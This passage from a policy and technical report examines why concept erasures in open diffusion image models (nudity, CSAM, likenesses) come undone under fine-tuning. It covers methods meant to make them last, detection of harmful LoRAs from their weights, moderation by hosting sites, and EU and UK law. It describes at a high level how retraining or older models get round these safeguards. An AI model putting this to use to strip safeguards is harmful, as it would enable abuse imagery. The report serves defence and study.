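ResAlign also stayed effective on SDXL, where LoRA training raised the rate from 3.3% to at most 5.9%. When the researchers mixed unsafe pictures into the training data, ResAlign's rate also rose, but less than the rates of the other methods. Li, Gu and colleagues think perfect resistance to such data is very difficult and perhaps impossible, because a person can always teach the model the erased content as if it were new.

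The ResAlign paper suggests that the method works by finding a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the model's ability to generate harmful images. The paper's proof treats fine-tuning as a small random change, but real training moves weights in particular directions, so this is only a partial explanation. ResAlign needs inappropriate images to train on, which rules out using it directly on CSAM.

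### Making relearning damage the model

Meta-unlearning also simulates later training, but it is designed for cases where the user deliberately teaches the model the erased concept. Gao, Pang and colleagues (*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, 2024) observe that a model with nudity erased can still draw skin, which makes nudity easier to relearn. They therefore adjust the weights so that relearning the erased concept damages related abilities.

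Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the model's error on pictures of the erased concept, and $g_r$ the gradient of its error on related harmless pictures. A training step of size $\tau$ on the erased concept moves the weights by $-\tau g_f$, which changes the error on the harmless pictures by approximately

$$-\tau\,g_f\cdot g_r$$

Normally the gradient of the error on the erased concept, $g_f$, and the gradient of the error on harmless pictures, $g_r$, point in similar directions, so a fine-tuning step that lowers one error also lowers the other. Meta-unlearning makes $g_f\cdot g_r$ negative, so relearning the concept raises the error on harmless pictures. For example, if the step size is $\tau=0.1$, $g_f=(1,0)$ and $g_r=(-0.5,\,0.2)$, one step raises that error by about 0.05. The method also shrinks $g_f$, so each step teaches the model less of the erased concept.

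The researchers added this objective to several erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the models further. The table gives the percentage of pictures showing nudity after the longest training of each kind. The figure for the unedited model was 97.2%.

| Erasure method | Retrained on nudity | Same, with meta-unlearning | Trained on harmless pictures | Same, with meta-unlearning |
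|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 34.5 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 4.2 |
| SDD | 54.2 | 48.6 | 18.3 | 7.8 |
| UCE | 36.6 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| RECE | 22.5 | 13.4 | 7.8 | 5.6 |

Meta-unlearning was designed to stop people from deliberately retraining a model to produce erased content, but it did more to prevent that content from returning by accident. When combined with ESD, it roughly doubled the training needed to bring back a given amount of nudity.

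The damage to related abilities may not last, either. In one example, the first step of retraining on nudity left a model unable to draw a recognisable woman. Its pictures of women improved as training continued, but their quality stayed low. Training on clearly harmless pictures caused no such damage. An artist who trained the model on life drawings might still cause it, but Gao and colleagues did not test material that close to the erased concept.

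### Giving the model something else to draw

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for why erasures reverse in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. Many methods push the weights towards a target that training never quite reaches, while also holding them near their original values to protect other content. The weights therefore never settle at a stable point, and ordinary training can move them back towards where they started.

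Their remedy, DiMUM, teaches the model a definite substitute. The training program pairs each prompt for the erased concept with a picture of something else, and applies the usual training formula:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{keep}}+\beta\,\mathbb E\,\bigl\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_u)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $c_u$ is a prompt for the erased concept, $x_t$ is a noisy version of the substitute picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it, and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{keep}}$ is the ordinary error on content to preserve. Both parts of the loss have a target that the model can learn, so training can converge on a new solution.

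The researchers tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had learned 50 art styles. They replaced Van Gogh's style with abstract art, then trained the model on pictures in the other styles. For three lengths of erasure, the table gives the highest percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style during that later training.

| Method | Shortest erasure | Medium | Longest |
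|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| SalUn | 78 | 39 | 9 |
| SHS | 60 | 35 | 12 |
| DiMUM | 17 | 2 | 1 |

DiMUM's longest erasure came with a greater distance from the reference pictures, 48.1 compared with 41.0 for SalUn (lower is better). The advantage of a definite substitute also fits Suriyakumar and colleagues' suggestion that UCE resists concept resurgence because it ties an erased name directly to something general.

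These results do not justify calling the erasure "irreversible". On a much smaller model, cats erased with DiMUM returned in up to 25% of pictures, although a longer erasure brought that below 6%. Yuan and colleagues did not retrain a model on the erased content itself. Such retraining could replace the substitute just as the substitute replaced Van Gogh's style. DiMUM also changes what the model draws for certain prompts without training it to be worse at the erased style, so a learned embedding or an image prompt might still produce that style.

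### Choosing which weights carry the edit

*Erased but Recoverable* introduced SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure), which controls where in the network the edit goes. Each attention layer contains several heads that compute attention in parallel, each with its own portion of the weight matrices. Fine-tuning changes the outputs of some heads much more than those of others.

To find the stable heads, the researchers fine-tuned an unedited model on dogs, cats, backpacks, toy cars and flowers. They used LoRA and two other methods: DreamBooth, which teaches a model one subject from a few pictures, and Custom Diffusion, which does so by changing only a small part of the model. They then compared each head's output before and after training, using the same prompts and starting noise:

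$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac{\|U_0^{\top}U_s\|_F^2}{r},\qquad D=\left|\log\frac{m_s}{m_0}\right|$$

The columns of $U_0$ and $U_s$ are the $r$ main directions of the head's output before and after training, and $m_0$ and $m_s$ are its average sizes. Sim is 1 if the directions stay the same and 0 if every new direction is at right angles to all the old ones. Suppose a head's output has one main direction, which turns from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), while its average size doubles. Then Sim is 0.8² = 0.64 and $D$ is log 2, or about 0.69. A head ranks highly if Sim stays high and $D$ stays low under all three training methods.

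SHACE freezes the 30 cross-attention heads ranked most stable during erasure, so the edit is stored in other weights. Later training disturbs the stable heads least, but an edit stored in them might still fade, because fine-tuning models erased by other methods left these heads' outputs closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs were. SHACE erases concepts with ESD's formula, combined with TICoE's blended phrasings and picture analysis.

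The tests use two main scores. The plain success rate is the share of ordinary prompts for the erased concept that produce a picture where a classifier detects the concept. The optimised success rate is the same share after a program has searched for wording that brings the concept back. Lower is better for both, and the less they rise after fine-tuning, the more persistent the edit. The table shows the results for guns erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the plain rate first and the optimised rate second.

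| Method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.51 | 0.06 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.46 |
| UCE | 0.08 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.42 | 0.14 / 0.56 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.38 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 / 0.36 | 0.08 / 0.56 | 0.04 / 0.36 | 0.08 / 0.34 |
| SHACE | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.18 | 0.02 / 0.22 |

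The LoRA column shows why both scores matter. ESD's plain rate rose only from 0.02 to 0.06, but its optimised rate tripled to 0.60. The LoRA therefore made guns much easier to recover without making them common on ordinary prompts.

SHACE has the lowest rates after all three kinds of training, but it also started lower than ResAlign. ResAlign's plain rates rose by no more than 0.04, compared with 0.06 for SHACE. For nudity, ResAlign's main focus, ResAlign's optimised rate rose by at most 0.02 from 0.38, while SHACE's rose from 0.14 to as much as 0.32. SHACE therefore does better than ResAlign mainly because it erases concepts more thoroughly at release, rather than because its erasure lasts better.

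A further experiment varied which heads SHACE froze before the DreamBooth test:

| Frozen heads | Plain rate, before and after | Optimised rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 → 0.34 | 0.04 → 0.44 |
| 30 at random | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| 30 least stable | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| 30 most stable | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.10 → 0.16 |

Freezing heads clearly helped, but random heads worked as well as stable ones on plain prompts. Choosing stable heads mostly improved resistance to optimised prompts before any fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for restricting where an edit goes than for the theory about stable heads. Most scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so many of these differences amount to one or two pictures.

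### Why the dog test is mild

The standard fine-tuning in these tests used four pictures of a dog, and dogs were also among the subjects the researchers used to choose the stable heads. SHACE did about as well when they fine-tuned on a person or a vase, trained for longer, or used two fine-tuning methods that had played no part in choosing the heads. But dogs have little in common with guns, nudity or Van Gogh, and none of the tests used harmless pictures chosen for their resemblance to the erased concept. Work on concept resurgence suggests that fine-tuning on related material brings back more of what was erased. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0.

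*Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that SHACE and similar methods offer no guarantee against direct retraining on the erased concept. It suggests that reliable protection may require safety constraints that stay in force throughout later training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could impose such constraints or use the detachable safety LoRA that Kim and colleagues propose, but users of open weights could omit either.

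### Tests on transformer models

The main tests of ResAlign, meta-unlearning, DiMUM and SHACE all used U-Nets. According to the SHACE paper, the search for stable heads must be repeated for every new base model. Nobody has shown that the search works when the same heads process text and image together.

Alam and colleagues did test persistence on a transformer, Stable Diffusion 3, but only for ESD and UCE. Their robustness score is

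$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmful output after harmless fine-tuning, so no change gives 0.5 and a higher score is better.

| Method | Captions in other languages | Artistic and medical pictures | General pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| UCE | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

By this formula, only ESD lost any safety, and only after training with captions in other languages. But some of the paper's scores don't fit the formula. SalUn left harmful output at 0.2 out of 100, so $R$ could not exceed 0.55 even if later training removed all of it, yet the paper reports 0.73 for general pictures. The ranking is more useful than the numbers, and UCE scored higher than ESD in all three conditions, as it did on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The paper also reports the same kind of failure on FLUX, so moving to a transformer does not by itself make older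 erasure methods persist.

### When older models remain available

Even a very persistent edit protects only the model that contains it. Yuan and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is publicly available, and Sun and colleagues were still using it as their starting point in 2026. Someone who wants erased content can reverse the edit in a new model or use an older model that never had one. The cost to that person is roughly

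$$\min(C_{\mathrm{reverse}},\,C_{\mathrm{old}})$$

where $C_{\mathrm{old}}$ covers the extra attempts and poorer results that come with the older model. If reversing the edit takes 10 hours and the older model costs the user 2 hours of extra attempts, raising the first figure to 100 hours changes nothing. The edit matters when the older model can't do the job, for example because the user wants the realism of a current model or its ability to combine several reference pictures.

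Sharing weakens even that protection, as it does with filtered models, because only one person has to reverse the edit and upload the result. The tests measure how much content returns after a fixed amount of training, not how much time or money a determined person would need to restore it, so they don't show whether the extra time or expense would deter anyone.

The case for lasting safety edits is stronger when users aren't trying to undo them. A studio that fine-tunes a new model on its own characters has nothing to gain from switching to an older model without safeguards, but it may weaken the new model's safeguards without noticing. ResAlign and meta-unlearning both greatly reduced this accidental return of removed content. The extra work is also modest. ResAlign took about an hour on one data-centre graphics processor for Stable Diffusion 1.4, though a current model would take longer.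 Lasting edits are therefore worth building into new releases, provided developers don't rely on them to stop someone who is willing to retrain the model or switch to another.

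## What the sites that host add-ons can check and remove

A developer cannot stop people from training LoRAs on an open base model, but many of those LoRAs reach other users through a few model-sharing sites. Each site decides what it accepts, what appears in its search results and what it deletes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, whose variants circulate largely through a few sites, including Civitai. Decisions by a handful of companies can therefore affect much of the supply.

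### Labels, sample pictures and test runs

The easiest check is to read the name, tags and description the uploader wrote. Hawkins and colleagues identified thousands of likeness models from these alone, but an uploader can leave out anything that would break a rule.

Some files also contain records that the training software wrote automatically. For the UK AI Security Institute study *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions and training records of 63,288 image-generation LoRAs from one large site. Only 21% had a detailed record, with information about the training pictures and captions. Another 45% had little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

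Sample pictures show only what the uploader chose to display, and Hugging Face makes them optional. A host could generate its own pictures with each LoRA, but it would have to guess which prompts to try, and the results would vary with the base model and any other LoRAs loaded. Checking whether a likeness LoRA can produce sexual pictures would also mean making NCII. If the host suspects a file was made to produce CSAM, generating a test picture may be illegal. A host therefore needs a way to find out what a file does without running it.

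### Reading a LoRA's weights

Africa and colleagues look for the training subject in the weight update itself, $\Delta W=BA$. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the update into parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Vectors are columns here, as in UCE's formula. In the strongest part, $v_1$ determines which inputs have an effect, $u_1$ is the direction that the LoRA adds to the layer's output, and $\sigma_1$ is the strength. For example,

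$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}=5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This update adds (3, 4) to the output when the input is (1, 0), and nothing when the input is (0, 1). Its $u_1$ is (0.6, 0.8). A LoRA twice as strong would add (6, 8) but have the same $u_1$, so $u_1$ shows the direction of what the LoRA adds but not its strength.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team takes $u_1$ from each of 16 cross-attention matrices and joins them into a list of 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier then predicts the training subject from that list. The host can run this check without a prompt, an image or a graphics processor.

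Instead of training harmful LoRAs, the researchers used apparent age as a lawful proxy and trained LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. They trained others on harmless subjects such as birds, scenes, objects and textures. They varied the training settings so that the classifier could not rely on them. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random LoRA from the right category above a random one from another category. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

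| Base model | Seven subjects | Age group | Animal genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| SDXL | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.998 |

The method works on all three base models, including a transformer, but a host would have to train a separate classifier for each because the models' layers differ in size and number. That seems feasible, since about 80 LoRAs per subject gave nearly the full accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The FLUX result matters most in practice because 69% of the LoRAs in the survey were for FLUX models and 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

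The team also compared its method with an earlier one by Suriyakumar and others, which loads the LoRA into the base model, runs the denoiser on random noise with an empty prompt and reads the network's internal signals. The earlier method scored lower on age (0.967) but slightly higher on the seven subjects (0.986). Combining the two raised the score on the seven subjects to as much as 0.995, so a host with enough computing power could use both.

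The age scores probably overstate what a host would achieve, because all the faces came from one collection. In a separate test, the team trained a bird detector on LoRAs from one picture collection and tried it on LoRAs from another. It scored 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the team trained it on both collections.

A host also needs to know more than age, because a LoRA trained on innocent pictures of children should trigger this detector too. Africa and colleagues say that a detector that works on harmless proxies may not work on LoRAs that combine children and sexual content. A host cannot infer a user's intent from the weights either. A likeness LoRA trained on ordinary portraits would look the same whether or not someone later used it to make NCII.

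### Detecting sexual training material

In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) tested whether a LoRA's weights reveal sexual training material. They first built 100,000 harmless LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in ten broad classes, such as dogs, cars and fruit. With 50,000 of these LoRAs, a classifier given all the weights identified the class 93% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 1,000, its accuracy fell to 16%.

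Much of that difficulty came from giving the classifier nearly 100,000 numbers per LoRA. When the researchers tried each layer separately on the smallest collection, the best one, a cross-attention value layer, reached 97%. Africa and colleagues' method uses the same kind of layer on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Duszenko and Bielak then trained 160 more LoRAs, half on sexually explicit anime and manga and half on neutral subjects from their main collection. A classifier separated the two groups with 98% accuracy. But the neutral subjects came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so the classifier may have learned to tell LoRAs trained on drawings from those trained on photographs. Each test also covered only 32 LoRAs, and the researchers chose the best-performing layer during evaluation, which tends to inflate the score. A fairer test would compare LoRAs trained on explicit drawings with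 LoRAs trained on harmless drawings in the same style.

### From a flag to a decision

A site with tens of thousands of LoRAs needs a very low rate of false alarms. When Africa and colleagues applied their age detector to 627 LoRAs of unrelated subjects and 100 LoRAs of people with no age label, it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group.

These are good results, but a detector with no false alarms in 627 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.5%. On a site with 50,000 LoRAs, 50 of them harmful, a detector that found 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would flag 45 harmful files and about 250 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

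The detector is therefore better suited to prioritising files for review than to deleting them automatically. Review is also hard, because the reviewer can't generate a picture to check whether the detector was right. Africa and colleagues propose combining weight inspection with training records and with software that recognises known abuse images. They also invite law-enforcement bodies to test the method under more realistic conditions.

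### Editing a LoRA before sharing it

A host could also change a file instead of rejecting it. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for people who want to share a LoRA of themselves or their work but don't want others to make sexual or violent pictures with it. The owner names the unwanted content, and the site edits the LoRA before publishing it.

For each cross-attention matrix, LoRAShield looks for an edited update $\Delta\hat W$ that minimises

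$$\bigl\|(W+s\,\Delta\hat W)c_u-(W+s\,\Delta W)c_h\bigr\|^2+\eta\,\|\Delta\hat W-\Delta W\|^2$$

where $W$ belongs to the base model, $\Delta W$ is the original update, $s$ is its strength, $c_u$ is the embedding of the unwanted concept and $c_h$ that of a harmless one. The first term redirects the unwanted word, as UCE does. The second keeps the edited LoRA close to the original, and $\eta$ sets the balance.

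Suppose the base model has one weight, 1, and the LoRA adds 0.5. If $c_u=1$, $s=1$ and the harmless output is 0, the first term alone would change the LoRA's update to −1. With $\eta=0.1$, the best compromise is about −0.86, which reduces the response to the unwanted word from 1.5 to 0.14. The edit therefore removes the LoRA's original contribution and cancels most of the base model's response, but the base model's response returns when the LoRA is unloaded.

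A language model also supplies related and contrasting words, so the edit covers more than one term. The program then works on the weights alone, without the owner's training pictures.

Chen and colleagues tested two style LoRAs, before and after editing, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular models derived from it. For prompts seeking nudity, NudeNet's scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 with the original LoRAs and from 0.02 to 0.13 with the edited ones. The evidence on violence is weaker. For LoRAs of a politician and a cat, the pictures' CLIP similarity to "bloody" fell by 1.4 to 3 points, compared with a fall of 3.7 to 7.2 points in similarity to "nude" for the style LoRAs. Chen and colleagues report no separate detector for blood.

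After the edit, pictures matched harmless prompts almost as well as before, and no average score fell by more than 0.6 points. On one measure, the edit changed pictures less than a new random starting point did. A second measure, which compares whole sets of pictures, gave the same result for three of the LoRAs, but for the cat LoRA the edit changed pictures more than a new starting point did on all three base models.

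The edit still worked when the team loaded a second LoRA. The nudity score was 0.08, compared with 0.70 for the unedited version. Tests with more LoRAs are less informative because the unedited version's score fell too, eventually to 0.06.

Each edit took about 14 seconds and 0.23 GB of graphics memory, while ESD took about 6,100 seconds and 17.8 GB to edit a full model. At that speed, one processor could edit roughly 6,000 uploads a day, though a backlog of 100,000 LoRAs would take 16 days.

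LoRAShield suits owners who agree to share a LoRA but want to limit its uses. Someone who uploads a stranger's likeness has no reason to request the edit. A site could apply it to every upload, but the stranger's likeness would still be available for any use the site had not thought to block, so deleting the LoRA makes more sense. The edit also would not affect copies people had already downloaded, and nobody has shown that LoRAShield works on transformers.

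### How the sites' rules changed

Civitai at first allowed models of real people but banned sexual pictures of them. It tightened its rules under outside pressure. In December 2023, after an investigation by 404 Media, the cloud company OctoML began blocking some requests that Civitai's users sent to OctoML's servers, the outlet reported in *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML stopped working with Civitai the same month. In 2024 Civitai published child-safety commitments, including one to assess its own generative models for their potential to produce CSAM.

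The largest changes came in 2025, when payment companies intervened. In April, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor still stopped serving it in May. Civitai said that from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for Buzz, the site's currency for generating pictures (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

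Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, then announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person. The ban applied to private individuals as well as celebrities, and included non-sexual images. Civitai said specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks. It also cited new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

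Many uploaders moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art. In July, that site also restricted pornographic and celebrity content under pressure from payment processors and described the change as temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Base-model developers can also force a host to act. Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from the site's own image generator on 30 July.

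Civitai later divided its site. Civitai says that Civitai Green opened in August 2025 as a filtered view without adult content, then became a separate site with its own currency, which people can buy by card. According to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, an advertisement by the competitor Sogni, Civitai made a larger split in April 2026, moving its full catalogue, generator and adult community to a second address that accepts only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* from July 2026 mention features on both addresses.

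The dispute at Hugging Face has been about enforcement, since its policy already forbade sexual content made without explicit consent when users uploaded the models that Civitai had banned. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found such models still available in July 2025, more than a week after 404 Media reported on them.

A year later, after the AI Forensics test of its image-editing tools, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some tool developers use. According to the Joint Economic Committee letter, the company reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole site was not technically possible. The letter includes a question about what prevented the company from doing so. Each Space runs its own program, so a single filter might not fit all of them, but that doesn't explain why the company could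 not require an output checker in the most popular image-editing Spaces.

Enforcement was still patchy in November 2026, at least for another kind of model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but that many others with their safeguards stripped out remained. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 such models.

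### What removal achieves

404 Media expected Civitai's ban on content depicting real people to significantly hamper the production of NCII, at least for a time. The effect is probably greatest for casual users. A person who relied on Civitai's own generator would need another service, or a suitable computer and some technical knowledge. Someone who had already downloaded a LoRA of a real person could still use it.

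Overall activity on the site is a poor guide to this effect. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a Civitai user's follow-up count, reports that users published 12% fewer pictures in the first four days of July 2025 than the average for the same days in March to June. The count also includes harmless pictures, and those four days included a US public holiday.

Re-uploading offset some of the ban's effect. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their files, and users had begun organising an archive before the announcement, according to 404 Media. The 5,000 or more models that reached Hugging Face equal about 15% of the celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Many of the rest may have become harder to find, but the archivists probably saved the most popular ones first, and copies may exist elsewhere. Civitai could have given other hosts digital fingerprints of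 the files it removed so that they could recognise identical copies on upload.

Payment companies can limit this kind of displacement because they deal with many sites at once. After Tensor.Art changed its rules, 404 Media reported that people who made pornographic and celebrity models were running out of easy places to host them. But card companies have less influence over a site that accepts only cryptocurrency. Such a site will probably lose some casual customers, who may not want to buy cryptocurrency.

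Payment companies' demands also restrict much more than abuse. The April 2025 rules banned fictional material with no real victim. The May ban made no exception for consent, so an actor who trained a LoRA on her own face could no longer share it on Civitai, even for harmless pictures. Artists who drew only landscapes also lost customers when card payments stopped.

A rule based on consent would spare that actor, but the site would have to check that the uploader was the person shown or had her permission. A total ban is easier to enforce and leaves less room for false claims of consent. For files whose status is unclear, a site could suspend downloads and use in its generator while the uploader appeals. This would limit the harm from a dangerous file without permanently deleting an artist's work by mistake.

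## What the law asks of developers, add-on authors, hosts and users

Model-sharing sites and their users are subject to laws as well as the sites' own policies, and the European Union and Britain both added new laws in 2026. These laws rarely mention LoRAs or weights. They assign duties to roles such as provider, supplier and host, and one person may fill several of these roles by training a LoRA, uploading it and running a public demonstration of it.

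### Companies that release base models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models" since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that turns text into pictures or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The Commission treats this figure as a guide and allows for exceptions above and below it.

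A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or appoint a representative, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

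To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights, license the model so that people can use, change and redistribute it, and not make money from it. Requiring payment for commercial use counts as making money, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The small FLUX.2 model that Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0 could therefore qualify. MiniMax's H3 probably could not, because its licence excludes commercial use by larger companies.

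Some older image generators may fall below the threshold altogether. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. If the processors were Nvidia A100s, each could perform at most about $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations a second, which gives an upper limit of

$$150{,}000\times3{,}600\times3.12\times10^{14}\approx1.7\times10^{23}$$

Processors rarely run at full speed during training. At 40% of full speed the total would be about $0.67\times10^{23}$, just under the threshold.

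None of the duties so far requires a developer to filter nudity out of the training data or to ensure that concepts erased from a model stay erased. A duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a model's training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 60 times the upper bound for Stable Diffusion 2.0, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

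The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act that year but did not change this date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### People who fine-tune a model or train a LoRA

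Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. In guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) set the dividing line at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. Suppose a person trains a LoRA for one hour on one processor, and the original took 150,000 GPU-hours on similar processors. The LoRA's share is

$$\frac{1}{150{,}000}\approx0.0007\%$$

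One-third of the original would be 50,000 GPU-hours, which is 50,000 times what this person's run used. The one-hour run is an assumption and the 150,000 hours come from a research paper, but neither figure needs to be exact, because even a 1,000-hour run would reach only 2% of the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is one-third of $10^{23}$ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. At the speed assumed above, that is about 74,000 hours on one A100, still far more than a hobbyist would attempt. A modifier who exceeded the threshold would have to document only the modification and its training data.

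The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how the change affects safety. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, LoRA training on harmless portraits restored the ability to depict almost every celebrity that had been erased. The Commission set a high computing threshold so that people could build on existing models without heavy paperwork. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act. For now, though, almost nobody who shares a LoRA has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

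### The European ban on nudification systems

The AI Act also addresses intimate images directly, through two prohibitions added by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both have applied since 2 December. The Council, which represents the member states, introduced the idea in March 2026, and Parliament put forward a similar ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had not proposed the prohibitions.

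The first prohibition covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter CSAM. Both prohibitions apply to placing the system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

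The ban covers providers of general-purpose AI as well as apps built for undressing people, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they can sell in the EU. Ordinary photo editing stays legal. Cuatrecasas explains that a change to an existing picture isn't "manipulation" if it exposes no more of the person's intimate parts and doesn't alter the nature of any sexual activity shown.

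The AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so open-source release is no defence. But the ban applies to AI *systems*, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system only once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A website that undresses people in uploaded photographs is clearly a system, but a LoRA file may not be, because it does nothing until a user loads it into other software.

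It is also unclear what counts as an adequate safeguard in an open model, since users can remove an output checker and often reverse safety edits to the weights. Open developers can comply if regulators judge safeguards on the model as released, but few current methods would pass if regulators expect them to withstand foreseeable changes. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

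### British offences for making and supplying tools

Britain has used criminal law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, creates an offence in England and Wales of making, adapting or supplying a tool for producing fake intimate images. It also creates an offence covering tools that produce child sexual abuse images, with matching versions for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

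| | Tools for fake intimate images | Tools for child sexual abuse images |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | The same acts, and possession |
| Test of purpose | A reasonable person would consider the tool to be for that use | Someone made or adapted the tool for that use |
| Main defence | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | The defendant did not know, or have cause to suspect, what the tool was |
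| Longest prison sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not yet in force on 25 August 2026 |

People who possess or supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images can use not knowing as a defence, but people who make or adapt one cannot.

Both offences cover any "thing", which includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. A LoRA is information in electronic form, so the British offences can apply to a bare file, whereas it is unclear whether the EU ban does. Judging purpose is harder. A LoRA whose description advertises undressing would fail the reasonable-person test. A likeness LoRA trained on ordinary portraits might pass, depending on its tags, its sample pictures and where its author shared it. A general base model would probably pass too, since most people use it for other things.

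The Act doesn't list the reasonable steps that would protect a supplier, and defendants have to prove that they took them. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police non-statutory guidance on the offence, but courts will decide which steps are enough. A company that runs a LoRA behind a prompt filter and an output checker would have a better case than an author who shares the same LoRA without any check on who uses it, who would have little evidence of having taken reasonable steps.

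Directors and managers can also face prosecution if they consented to or connived at their company's offence. British nationals and companies can commit these offences abroad, so moving the server to another country would not let them avoid liability.

The child-abuse offence could make safety testing harder once it takes effect. Its defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, but not a company that knowingly keeps an illegal LoRA to study it. Ministers planned a separate power to authorise organisations to hold such tools for testing. Without authorisation, a host that identifies an illegal LoRA would be safer deleting it than keeping it to improve a detector.

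### Sites that host models and add-ons

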